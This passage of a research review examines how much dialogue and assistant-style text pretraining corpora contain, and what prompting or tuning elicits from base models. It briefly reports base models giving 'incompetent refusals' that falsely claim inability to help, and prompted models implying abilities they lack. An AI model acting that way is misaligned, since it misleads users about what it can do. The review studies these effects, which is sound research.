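Leaving out the books, these sources make up 9.5% of the training text. The mix is very different from that of the web, since Stack Exchange has about six times the share that all Q&A forums have in WebOrganizer's corpus. This was deliberate, as Gao and colleagues hoped that including Stack Exchange would make models better at answering questions. That is a version of the format claim, but they did not test it separately.

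Dolma, a later open corpus, has much less dialogue from named sources. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) lists 89 billion tokens from Reddit out of 3,059 billion, or 2.9%. Web pages make up 81% of the corpus and probably contain most of its dialogue. The Reddit documents average only about 240 tokens, which suggests they are single posts rather than whole threads. If so, many replies appear without the comment they respond to, and a model can't learn much about turn-taking from them.

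The share of books has fallen even more steeply. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, reports that books made up about 15% of The Pile, 4.5% of the data for Meta's first Llama model and 0.2% of Dolma. Dolma's successor, Dolma 3, has no book source. Web pages still contain some fiction, but quoted speech in novels is unlikely to be a main source of assistant behaviour in models trained on these newer corpora.

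Converting web pages to plain text can also remove the signs that a page is a dialogue. Freeburg describes a rule in C4, an influential web corpus from 2019, that kept only lines ending in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or similar. Soldaini and colleagues adopted a version of it for Dolma's web pages. Such a rule would delete an interviewer's name on a line of its own, perhaps running two speakers' words together. It would keep "How do I make tiramisu?" as the heading of an FAQ entry, but delete "Tiramisu" or "How to make tiramisu" above a recipe. In these corpora, the filter may therefore have weakened the link between questions and answers less than the link between headings and text, on which the recombination account partly relies.

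### How much each format resembles an assistant exchange

None of these surveys measures how similar a format is to a conversation with an assistant. But the definition of assistant-style behaviour suggests what to compare: whether the parties take turns, whether the reply is relevant, complete and helpful, whether it stops, and whether one party is there to serve the other. On that basis, a plausible ranking from most to least similar is:

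1. An expert's full answer to a stranger, as on Stack Exchange. One person has a problem and another solves it for them, usually in a reply that makes sense by itself. The main difference is that the page continues after the answer, with comments, corrections and rival answers. Some of the answers are also wrong or impatient.
2. An FAQ. The answers are relevant and self-contained, and someone wrote them to help the reader. But there is no real second party, since the same organisation usually writes the questions. The most likely text after an answer is another question, so a base model that answers and then invents a new question may be continuing an FAQ correctly.
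3. An interview. Two speakers take turns, one asks and the other knows more, and later questions depend on earlier answers. The interviewee is not there to serve the interviewer, though, and may be promoting a book or avoiding the question.
4. A comment thread. People do respond to each other, but any number of them can join in and nobody has to answer. A reply may be a joke, an insult or a change of subject.
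5. A play. The layout, with a name before each speech, is very close to a chat template. The content is not, because characters usually want something from each other and seldom give complete explanations. A line is often relevant only to someone who knows the plot.
6. Speech quoted in a novel. A doctor or a butler may well answer helpfully, but the turns are short, narration interrupts them, and the reader often has to work out who is speaking.

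Plays and interviews would move to the top if the ranking gave more weight to layout than to helpfulness. Higher-ranked formats also tend to have less text available. For example, comment sections take up ten times as much of WebOrganizer's corpus as Q&A forums do.

In all six formats, people seldom make a request like "Write a polite email to my landlord" and receive the email as the reply, although users often want this from assistants. Forum users mostly ask for information or advice, and characters in plays ask each other for favours. The corpora contain many emails and many requests, but they are mostly on different pages.

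Some text that isn't dialogue resembles an assistant's answer at least as closely as dialogue does. Tutorials, which include recipes and wikiHow pages, make up 3.6% of WebOrganizer's corpus, three times as much as Q&A forums and FAQs combined. Encyclopedia-style articles make up another 3.6%. Both typically name a subject and explain it fully, and they often end there. They have no second speaker, but they are better examples than most conversation of how an assistant should explain something fully and then stop.

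### Dialogue on other pages

WebOrganizer gives each page only one format. The large model is instructed to choose the most prominent format when a page has several. A recipe followed by readers' questions and the cook's replies will usually count as a tutorial. A news report that includes a long courtroom exchange counts as a news article, and a blog post with 50 comments may still count as a blog. A novel counts as creative writing no matter how much of it is dialogue.

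The amount of dialogue missed could be large because the other formats are so common. If, for illustration, a tenth of the text on pages outside the four dialogue formats were dialogue, it would add nearly nine percentage points to the 12%. The 12% also includes some text that is not dialogue, since a page labelled as a forum contains menus, signatures and other text that is not part of any exchange.

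Some newer datasets allow more than one label per document. Hojel and colleagues classified 23.6 billion pages by WebOrganizer's formats, adding a second format where a page fit two. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) annotated three billion documents and allowed any combination of 18 content types. Both methods could identify the recipe page as a tutorial with comments. But they label whole documents, so they can't show how much of the page is dialogue or whether anyone answered the readers' questions. That would require marking each question and reply within the text, as Huber and colleagues did for pages with the right tags.

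### What the amount implies

These surveys show that large web corpora contain billions of tokens of questions with answers, and several times as much other conversation.

The exact amount of Q&A text matters little for the selection account. WebOrganizer finds that Q&A forums and FAQs make up 1.2% of the corpus. If the true share were a tenth of that, then by the simple arithmetic, light tuning would need only about two more examples. A prompt that is a question may also give these pages far more weight than their share of the corpus.

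Counting the question-and-answer text and dialogue in a corpus does not show what a model learned from them. The corpora here contain both forum answers and tutorials, so their composition cannot show which of the two a model learned to answer questions from, if either. A corpus restricted to text from before 1931 would exclude every web forum but would still contain dialogue in plays, novels and printed interviews.

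## Assistant text inside newer base models

In web crawls that end in 2022, people wrote nearly all the dialogue for each other. Many newer base models have also trained on text that chatbots wrote or that developers collected to train chatbots. If one of these models answers questions well with little or no tuning, it may have learned to do so from assistant transcripts rather than from forums or plays.

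Assistant transcripts are another component c of the mixture, and they are much closer to the target of tuning than forum threads are. Even if this component is rare, a few distinctive tuning examples can bring it out. This confound is worst for the format claim, because instruction data could produce the behaviour that people credit to forums. It also affects the mapping claim, because a model that has trained on a million instructions is not really untuned.

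### Chatbot output and instruction data

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people soon began to post its answers online, where web crawlers collect them. Few pages are labelled as written by a chatbot, so it is hard to tell how much of this text a corpus contains. The release date is therefore a useful cut-off, because older web text can't contain ChatGPT's answers.

Developers also add instruction data deliberately, as Alibaba has done since its first Qwen models. According to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), Alibaba included this data in pretraining because earlier studies had found that it helps models do tasks with few or no examples in the prompt. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives better instruction following as a further reason, and adds that existing Qwen models generated some of the pretraining text. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) says that a finished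 assistant, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, generated material on mathematics, code and general knowledge for Qwen2.5's pretraining.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its OLMo models, so the amount of instruction and question-and-answer text is known. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists no instruction data among the 3.9 trillion tokens of OLMo 2's main pretraining stage. But the pool for mid-training contains 17 billion tokens of FLAN, which grew out of Wei and colleagues' work and collects tasks written as instructions, and 1.3 billion tokens of questions and answers from Stack Exchange.

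The next version contains more assistant text. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a mid-training mix of 100 billion tokens, of which 6% is instruction data, 14% is question-and-answer pairs written by language models, and 8% is "thinking traces", in which a model reasons at length towards an answer. The instruction data includes about 1.45 million documents from the collection behind the institute's Tülu 3 assistants. The Olmo 3 base model has trained on more than a thousand times as many instruction examples as *LIMA* used to make an assistant. The developers aimed to prepare the model for later tuning.

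This data leaves out the chat template and separates the turns with blank lines. In a trial that included the template's special markers, the model kept printing them in its answers. This disrupted the automatic scoring, and the model's score on a set of school maths problems fell from 49 to 0. When the same template was written in ordinary text instead of special markers, the model scored 46.

A base model can therefore have trained on many instructions without seeing its chat template. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a later Qwen model, produces gibberish in response to its template, and concludes that the chat format comes from later training. The template's markers may come from later training, but the gibberish is not evidence that the model never trained on requests and answers in plain text.

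Other developers do include the chat template. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a mid-training stage that comes before the official start of instruction tuning and consists of public tuning datasets and reasoning data, all formatted with the model's own chat template.

Mid-training can also be very long. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) lists recent coding models, including GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next, whose mid-training covers hundreds of billions of tokens, largely records of AI agents at work. Ordinary pretraining corpora contain almost no such records. The selection account would predict that a behaviour missing from the corpus needs far more training than *LIMA*'s 1,000 examples. But developers also use this stage to train models on very long documents, which may account for some of its length.

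### Pages rewritten as questions and answers

Developers can also have a language model turn ordinary pages into questions and answers. For Olmo 3, GPT-4o-mini rewrote posts and comments from academic parts of Reddit as multiple-choice questions, and a Qwen assistant wrote reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages. The developers took a third set of pairs from Nemotron-CC, an Nvidia dataset that includes 487 billion tokens of question-and-answer text. These three sources supply the 14% of the mid-training mix mentioned above. By comparison, Q&A forums and FAQs make up 1.2% of WebOrganizer's corpus.

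The developers kept only the question-and-answer part of Nemotron-CC's synthetic text. In short trial runs, it raised scores on two groups of question-answering tests by 1.5 and 1.9 points, while the other four kinds of rewritten text, such as lists of facts, did worse than natural text. These gains may not support the format claim, because the tests themselves consist of questions, and a model trained on questions may do better on them without being more helpful to a user.

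### Filters that favour chatbot-like pages

A developer who adds no assistant text can still select for pages that resemble it. The DCLM filter, which more than triples the share of Q&A forums, is a small classifier trained on 200,000 examples of "high-quality" text and 200,000 ordinary web pages. According to *DataComp-LM* (2024), half of the "high-quality" examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic dataset for tuning assistants. The other half were questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", each with its top-scoring answer. The developers then kept the 10% of pages that the classifier scored highest.

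A classifier trained on such examples may learn to recognise their format as well as their quality. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) suggests that the filter may have learned to treat news and other text outside the question-and-answer format as low quality, based on cases such as a news article it misjudged. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt similarly suspect that "higher quality" corpora produce better benchmark scores partly because they contain more text that resembles the benchmarks.

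Many developers have adopted the filter or its examples. About 95% of OLMo 2's main pretraining text comes from the DCLM corpus. *GneissWeb* (2025) reuses the classifier, and *MiniCPM4* (2025) trains its own classifier with the same two sources among the good examples. Olmo 3's developers added two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat, to the good examples. They then repeated the highest-scoring web pages up to seven times in the pretraining data.

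A filter would probably raise the share of chatbot text in a recent crawl by ranking pasted chatbot answers near the top. One of Olmo 3's mid-training sources is a crawl of mostly scientific and educational sites, made between September 2024 and June 2025. The developers kept only the highest-scoring 2.8%. If every chatbot answer in the crawl passed this filter, their share of the text rose about 35-fold.

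### Newer models lose their lead after equal training

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt estimated how much such exposure affects benchmark scores. They call it "training on the test task", meaning practising the kind of task in a test without necessarily seeing the test's own questions. Because few developers publish their pretraining data, they used a model's date as a proxy for exposure. From late 2023, developers began to mention in technical reports that they had included instruction data in pretraining or used benchmark results to help choose their data mixes.

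They compared 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They modelled a model's accuracy A as

A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

C is the amount of computation in pretraining, c_e is the value of log C at which scores start to rise above chance, α is how fast they then rise, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

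The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage became small and statistically insignificant. Older models gained far more from the training, and some of them had started at chance level.

Two further experiments suggest that the newer models had more practice rather than more knowledge. First, the researchers tuned copies of the older models on the same material. The copies gained about as large a lead over the originals as the newer models had, and lost it when both copies and originals received further practice. Second, the researchers changed the format of the questions. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no advantage in the usual format, which scores the probability a model assigns to each answer.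 A large gap appeared when the researchers listed the options, as in MMLU, and asked the model to pick one. The gap on MMLU disappeared when they stopped listing the options.

The shared practice also largely removed the differences between model families. Before it, the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia, and no Pythia model did better than guessing on either test. Afterwards, scores in all three families followed much the same trend as computation increased.

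This evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred exposure from dates and scores. Neither test measures whether a model replies helpfully and then stops. But if training on a format can raise a maths test score by 19 points, it could easily change how readily a base model answers a request.

In a follow-up paper, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) recommend tuning all models alike by default before comparing them. This works for comparing models, but not for finding out what a model does before tuning. Research on latent behaviour needs models whose pretraining text contains no assistant data.

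### Qwen2.5 answers best without a template

Qwen2.5 shows how far a "base" model can depart from plain text prediction. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 competition maths questions, first with no template and then with each of two templates. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each output tried to answer the question or just continued the text, regardless of the answer's quality. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a suitable template. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question without a template, and less often with either template.

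A bare question is where a base model should be least certain what comes next, as in the tiramisu example. For the two Qwen2.5 models that specialise in mathematics, any addition to the bare question lowered the average score on five maths tests:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen's maths template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples first | 19.7 | 23.8 |
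| Template from DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 7.9 | 0.0 |

The pretraining data for these maths models included question-and-answer pairs from chat data. Liu and colleagues hypothesise that Alibaba joined each question directly to its answer and trained on the whole text. The model would have learned to produce an answer straight after a question, with no markers between them. Specialisation in mathematics does not seem enough to explain the result, since DeepSeek-Math-7B is also specialised in mathematics and still benefited from a template. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) likewise attributes the instruction following of Qwen2.5 base models to the synthetic data in their pretraining.

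The model that scores 0.0 with the DeepSeek template averages 38.2 when given only the question, so a researcher who tried only that template would have wrongly concluded that the model could not do mathematics at all.

DeepSeek-V3-Base answered questions least often without a template, and Liu and colleagues call it a "nearly pure base model". They base this on its behaviour, but a model could have trained on some instruction data and still not answer questions without a template.

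### Refusals before tuning

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, tested whether base models refuse harmful requests before developers train them to. They gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to a chat version of each. They counted an output as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI", and also read outputs as a check.

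On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

The researchers had to adjust the prompts for some models. The Qwen base model handled its chat template well, but Gemma mostly repeated the request or produced nonsense until they changed the template slightly. For LLaMA 1, they labelled the two speakers as user and assistant but left out the usual opening description of a helpful, polite AI, which might have given the model too much of a hint.

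Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were released after ChatGPT and could have picked up its refusals from the web. LLaMA 1's web text is all from before November 2022, yet it also refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were often short and blunt, while Vicuna, the chat model built on LLaMA 1, gave long, moralising explanations. Many of the Qwen and Gemma base models' refusals, however, already resembled a chat model's.

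The networks' internal activity differed in a similar way. In Qwen and Gemma, the base and chat versions appeared to share a direction associated with refusal. Strengthening it in the base models made them refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. The match was weaker in LLaMA 1, where strengthening the base model's own direction often led to what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", in which the model claims not to understand the request or to be unable to help.

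They conclude that chat tuning mostly strengthened an existing mechanism in Qwen and Gemma but may have changed more in LLaMA 1. ChatGPT output that leaked into the newer corpora could explain the difference, but they did not measure how much of it those corpora contain. The difference could also arise because LLaMA 1 is a weaker model, which sometimes just repeated the instruction.

Commenters on the post questioned whether the newer models were really base models. One suspected that they had undergone safety tuning before release and suggested testing Pythia, whose training data is public. A reply reported that Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests and often produced nonsense. It refused all of them when the prompt began with Vicuna's description of a helpful AI assistant, often by claiming to be unable to help. The reply gave no figure for harmless requests with this prompt, so Pythia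 may have refused almost everything.

Another commenter pointed to the instruction data in Qwen2 and suspected that Qwen 1.5 had some too. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues list Qwen 1.5 among the models with instruction data in their pretraining. The commenter also noted that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's corpus. If filtering removes most examples of people complying with harmful requests, refusals become a more likely continuation. The commenter later withdrew this explanation because it does not account for LLaMA 1, but still thought that filtering and synthetic data could be a large part of why newer base models refuse more eloquently.

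Others found the result unsurprising because assistants in ordinary text quite often refuse harmful instructions. One commenter said a base model would probably portray a "henchman" as having fewer scruples. This is the persona explanation, and it would be easy to test by changing the speaker's label.

Kissane and colleagues accepted that they knew too little about how Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were pretrained, and added this to the post as a limitation. They also warned against relying on the exact percentages, which small edits to the prompt can change a lot, and acknowledged that only one of their three models clearly predated ChatGPT. Qi and colleagues had already shown that some base models refuse.

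LLaMA 1 and Pythia are better evidence of what models learn from human-written text, because they never trained on ChatGPT's answers. Their responses suggest that such base models have a latent tendency to refuse harmful requests, though its strength varies greatly. The polished refusals of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 are much weaker evidence, because either model could have learned them from an assistant's answers.

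### Which base models are clean

In the table, "clean" means that a model's web text predates ChatGPT and that its developers do not report adding instruction data. Clean models have still trained on human questions and answers, such as the Stack Exchange pages in The Pile. Whether OLMo-7B-Feb2024 is clean matters because researchers have used it to test fine-tuning on very little data.

| Base model | Status | Reason |
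| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia | Clean | Trained on The Pile, which dates from before ChatGPT |
| LLaMA 1 | Clean | Web text from before November 2022 |
| Llama 2 | Probably clean | Text up to September 2022, but Meta has not published the corpus |
| OLMo-7B-Feb2024 | Doubtful | No instruction data reported, but its successor, OLMo 1.7, includes some |
| Llama 3 and 3.1 | Doubtful | Newer web text, in a mix that Meta chose using benchmark results |
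| Gemma 2 | Doubtful | Newer web text, with unsafe material filtered out |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Doubtful | Newer web text, though it seldom answers without a template |
| Qwen 1.5, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 | Known to contain assistant data | Instruction data or assistants' output in pretraining |
| OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 | Known to contain instruction data | Added in mid-training |

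## What untuned models do when they are prompted as assistants

Prompting doesn't change a model's parameters, so if a base model answers well after a few sample conversations, it already had the ability to answer in some form. Researchers at Anthropic prompted base models this way in 2021, about a year before ChatGPT was released, so those models can't have learned the behaviour from ChatGPT's answers.

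### Fourteen invented conversations

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, placed a prompt of about 4,600 words before the user's request. It contained 14 fictional conversations between a human and an AI assistant who is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it ad hoc, before they had any tests to optimise it for. They tried it on base models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

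After its answer, a prompted model goes on to write "Human:", the label that opens the user's next turn, and the chat software stops generating text when it detects this label. When researchers let models continue past that point, the models also wrote the user's turn, typically a line of thanks.

For one test the researchers wrote about 200 requests, each with a better and a worse answer, to cover helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a few other things. They scored each answer a to a request q by how much the request raised its probability:

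I(a, q) = log [ P(a | q) / P(a) ]

A model passed an item if the better answer had the higher score. Larger models did somewhat better even without the prompt. The prompt raised accuracy and made it grow faster with size. This held for harmlessness too, although the assistant never refuses anything in the prompt's 14 conversations. In use, the prompted models also often avoided harmful behaviour. The persona account explains this well, because a character who is polite and helpful in those conversations would probably not help with a crime.

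The prompt lowered the smaller models' scores on two tests of writing Python functions, but raised the scores of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Contractors who chatted with pairs of prompted models preferred the larger ones. The 200-million-parameter model won 16% of comparisons against the 52-billion model, the 3-billion model won 34% and the 13-billion model won 45%.

This growth with size may occur because larger models learned better assistant behaviour in pretraining, or just because they are better at continuing whatever pattern a prompt sets. Askell and colleagues lean towards the second explanation for the harmlessness results, since larger models were already known to learn more from examples in a prompt.

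Most of the 14 conversations were unnecessary. With only one of them in the prompt, the 52-billion-parameter model still won 47% of comparisons against the same model with all 14, and the 13-billion-parameter model won 44% in the same test. That fits the mixture calculation, in which the first few distinctive examples have most of the effect. However, the contractors never compared prompted models with unprompted ones, because an unprompted model would seldom keep to the dialogue format or stop.

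Askell and colleagues did not expect prompting to be enough. They worried that a prompted model can only imitate some blend of its training text, so it may imply that it can, for example, book a flight because a helpful person in that text could.

### Checking a tuned answer token by token

Prompting tests whether a base model can produce assistant-like answers of its own. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, also asked how far the base model would agree with an answer that a tuned model had already written. Their method has four steps:

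1. Give a request q to the tuned model and let it write its answer o₁, o₂, …, always taking the most probable token.
2. At each position t, give the base model the request and the tuned model's answer so far, which is q, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁.
3. List all possible next tokens in order of the probability the base model assigns them.
4. Find the rank of oₜ, the token the tuned model chose, in that list.

A position is *unshifted* if the rank is 1, *marginal* if it is 2 or 3, and *shifted* if it is 4 or more. Over 1,000 requests to Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% marginal and 7.8% shifted. Two other pairs of 7-billion-parameter models gave similar results, with 5% to 7% of positions shifted.

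The shifted tokens were mostly words related to style and safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember", "sorry" and "cannot", while the facts were mostly at unshifted positions. When asked for the smallest breed of dog, the chat model thanked the user, named the Chihuahua and gave its weight and length. The base model's ranking matched the chat model's choice for nearly all of the factual words, and the base model could write the answer itself once it was given the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

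The two models also agreed more as the answer went on. After about the first five tokens, the tuned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five, and near the end of an answer the base model often gave that choice a probability close to 1. This fits the mixture explanation, since each token in an assistant's style is further evidence that the text is an assistant's answer. But any long text, particularly a numbered list, narrows down what can follow, so the trend could have another cause.

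It is easy to read too much into the 77.7% figure. Many tokens in English are almost fully determined by the text before them, such as the second half of a long word, and even very different models would agree on those. More importantly, the base model never generated a whole response by itself. Whenever its choice differed from the tuned model's, the method used the tuned model's token before moving on to the next position.

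A simple bound shows how much help that is. A shifted token has at least three others ranked above it, so the base model gives it a probability of at most 1/4. An answer of 200 tokens with the average share of shifted positions has about 16 of them. If the base model sampled freely, the probability of that exact answer would be at most

(1/4)¹⁶ ≈ 1 in 4 billion

even if it were certain of all the other tokens. This exaggerates the difficulty, because many other wordings would be just as good. It is still clear that a model can agree on most tokens and hardly ever produce the answer. A single early token can decide whether the text turns into an answer or another question.

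The same result suggests that the missing choices are few and fairly uniform, so a general hint about style might supply most of them. Hewitt and colleagues later tried something similar with three hand-written rules that adjust a base model's token probabilities, while Lin and colleagues used a prompt.

### Three examples in a fixed style

Lin and colleagues' prompt, called URIAL, is 671 words long. It begins by describing a helpful, respectful and honest AI assistant, in wording they adapted from the instructions for Llama 2's chat version. Three requests with answers follow, about common types of renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answers imitate the style of ChatGPT. They open with a greeting, use a numbered list where it suits the question, and close with a short summary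 or an offer of more help. In the answer about torture, the assistant declines, sympathises and suggests going to the authorities.

To test it, the researchers collected 1,000 requests. GPT-4 rated the answers to the 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the answers to the 200 harmful ones for safety. The table shows the average of the six ratings. "Headings only" means the prompt contained just the request under the heading "Query" and the heading "Answer" with nothing under it.

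| Base model | Headings only | URIAL | Tuned version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

GPT-4 scored 4.80. The two stronger base models did slightly better with the prompt than with their developers' own tuning. In one case, tuning seems to have done harm. When asked whether Facebook had changed its company name, the prompted Mistral model correctly gave the new name, while the tuned version answered that the name had not changed.

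The style of the examples strongly affected the ratings. With three plainly written examples, Llama-2-7B averaged only 3.18. Its factuality rating was 3.56, against 4.16 with URIAL, although neither set of examples contained the facts needed to answer the questions. Perhaps the URIAL prompt leads the model to imitate a better-informed speaker, as the "Professor Smith" prompt did. Or perhaps GPT-4 gives higher factuality ratings to answers that resemble its own.

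About a third of Llama-2-7B's improvement over the bare headings comes from safety, which rose from 1.57 to 4.29. The largest model, Llama-2-70B, did not need the example that declines to help with torture to score well on safety. With only the written description and the renewable-energy example, it scored 4.88 for safety and 4.62 overall. But the description tells the model to avoid harmful content, so this result is weaker evidence of a latent tendency to refuse than the behaviour of Anthropic's models, whose sample conversations contained no refusals.

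Lin and colleagues expect tuning to remain necessary for programming, mathematics and agents, and they don't recommend replacing it in general. The prompted models were weak at programming and mathematics.

### How close the wording comes

A judge's rating shows whether two answers are about equally good, but two equally good answers can be very different. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, measured whether a prompted base model gives the same answers as a tuned one. They removed common function words from each answer, reduced the remaining words to their stems, and treated the answer as a set of stems. The similarity of two answers A and B is the share of all their stems that appear in both:

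J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Lake and colleagues used 50 open-ended questions from the *LIMA* data and 434 yes-or-no questions on controversial subjects. A tuned model's answers to the same question vary, so the similarity between them is a realistic target for the base model. Two answers from Llama-2-7B's chat version to the same question had an average similarity score of 0.34 for the open-ended questions and 0.36 for the controversial ones. With the most effective prompt, the base model's answers scored 0.33 and 0.31, respectively, against the chat version's. Lake and colleagues conclude that a prompted base model's answers can be about as similar to a tuned model's as the tuned model's answers are to each other.

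This conclusion needs two large qualifications. First, the most effective prompt included a summary of the chat version's answer to the same question, which gave the base model much of the content. Second, the base model was scored on only the closest of its five attempts, while the chat version's similarity to itself was averaged over all pairs of its answers. Averaging the base model's attempts too lowers its score on the controversial questions from 0.31 to 0.25.

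Without the summary, the base model's best of five answers to the controversial questions scored 0.11 with bare headings, 0.24 with URIAL, and 0.26 when the researchers replaced URIAL's three answers with ones the chat version had written. The best of five from Mistral's tuned model scored 0.25 against Llama's chat version, and the best from GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21. So the ordinary URIAL prompt brings the base model about as close to its chat version as another company's assistant is. This result is less striking than the headline one, but it doesn't depend on giving the base model the answer. Differences in length affect all these scores, since a short answer can't share many words with a long one.

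Lake and colleagues also studied how tuning changes the content of answers. On controversial questions, the base model usually answered yes or no, in 37 words on average, whereas the chat version usually presented both sides, in about 410 words. A single chat answer often covered the useful points from several base-model answers, and the points it left out tended to be unhelpful. They call this a move from *distributional pluralism*, where variety appears across answers, to *Overton pluralism*, where a single answer includes a range of reasonable views.

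This could be selection of a rarer kind of text, such as an encyclopedia article that sets out a controversy, or recombination of points from several kinds of text. Word overlap doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities. It isn't the simplest kind of selection, in which the base model's best short answer just becomes more common.

### Newer models and second questions

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more models and with a different benchmark, MT-Bench. In MT-Bench, a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10.

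| Base model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Second answer, URIAL | Second answer, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The first two rows support Lin and colleagues' result for the same two models, at least for first answers, but the result does not hold for the other models. Averaged over both answers, Llama-3-70B scored 6.40 with the prompt and 8.74 after tuning. Its first answers were hardly better than Llama-2-70B's when both were prompted, but much better when both were tuned. The three examples in the prompt did not elicit whatever Meta added to its tuning between the two generations.

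Scores for first answers rose as examples were added to the prompt, but levelled off once it held between 10 and 30, although the longest prompts had room for more than 200. Choosing examples carefully worked better. The researchers tried 100 candidates, kept the one that most improved the MT-Bench score, and repeated this twice more. The three additions raised Llama-3.1-8B's score for first answers from 6.95 to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the tuned version. But this procedure optimises for MT-Bench, and the same prompt raised the model's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate only from 7.3% to 8.2%.

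Untuned models fail most clearly in their second answers, partly because URIAL's examples all end after one answer. Adding a follow-up question to each example raised the score for Llama-3.1-8B's second answers from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73.

Prompting and tuning also give different results when they use the same examples. With up to 50 examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2's first answers in a conversation were about equally good either way. Beyond that, tuning kept improving them and prompting did not. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better at first, and tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match prompting with 20 or 30. For second answers, tuning was clearly better on both models, even though every training example had only one question and one answer. Adding more of these examples to the prompt made second answers worse, eventually worse than those of the base model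 with no examples.

A toy example from Askell and colleagues may help explain the difference between prompting and tuning. After a prompt that lists the numbers from 1 to 63, a model predicts 64. A model tuned on that list instead predicts lists that start at 1. Similarly, in a prompt made up of single exchanges, an unrelated question follows each answer, so a follow-up question breaks the pattern. Tuning on the same exchanges changes the model's predictions about conversations in general, without placing the new conversation at the end of a long list.

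### What the prompt supplies

Some of the success of prompting comes from the decoding settings rather than the examples. Lin and colleagues had the model always take its most probable next token and applied a penalty for repetition. Zhao and colleagues found that, under these settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.52 on first answers with no examples and 6.99 with URIAL. More random sampling could lower the unprompted model's score sharply but had little effect on the tuned version. In this model, the most probable continuation may therefore already be a reasonable answer, with other continuations probable enough that random sampling often picks one of them instead. Tuning removes much of that probability. However, the model was released well after ChatGPT and may have been trained on assistant text.

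Zhao and colleagues then examined the parts of the examples to find out what the model was using. The table gives scores for first answers with URIAL's three examples.

| What the prompt contains | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| The three questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| The three answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Each question with another question's answer | 5.04 | 5.69 |
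| Each question with its own answer | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Prompting with three answers and no questions works almost as well as prompting with three complete pairs. Since these examples don't show which answer fits which request, the model must have learned that link in pretraining. This is the best support for the mapping claim in any of the prompting experiments. Examples can still alter the link, though, because mismatched pairs made both models perform worse than they did with no examples. With six examples, complete pairs had a clearer advantage over answers alone, scoring 7.81 against 6.98 for Llama-3.1-8B.

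This evidence supports the selection claim less strongly. Good answers after a prompt show that a base model can produce the behaviour without any change to its parameters, but they do not show that tuning produces it in the same way. The gap on Llama 3 and the weak second answers suggest that tuning may do more than select.

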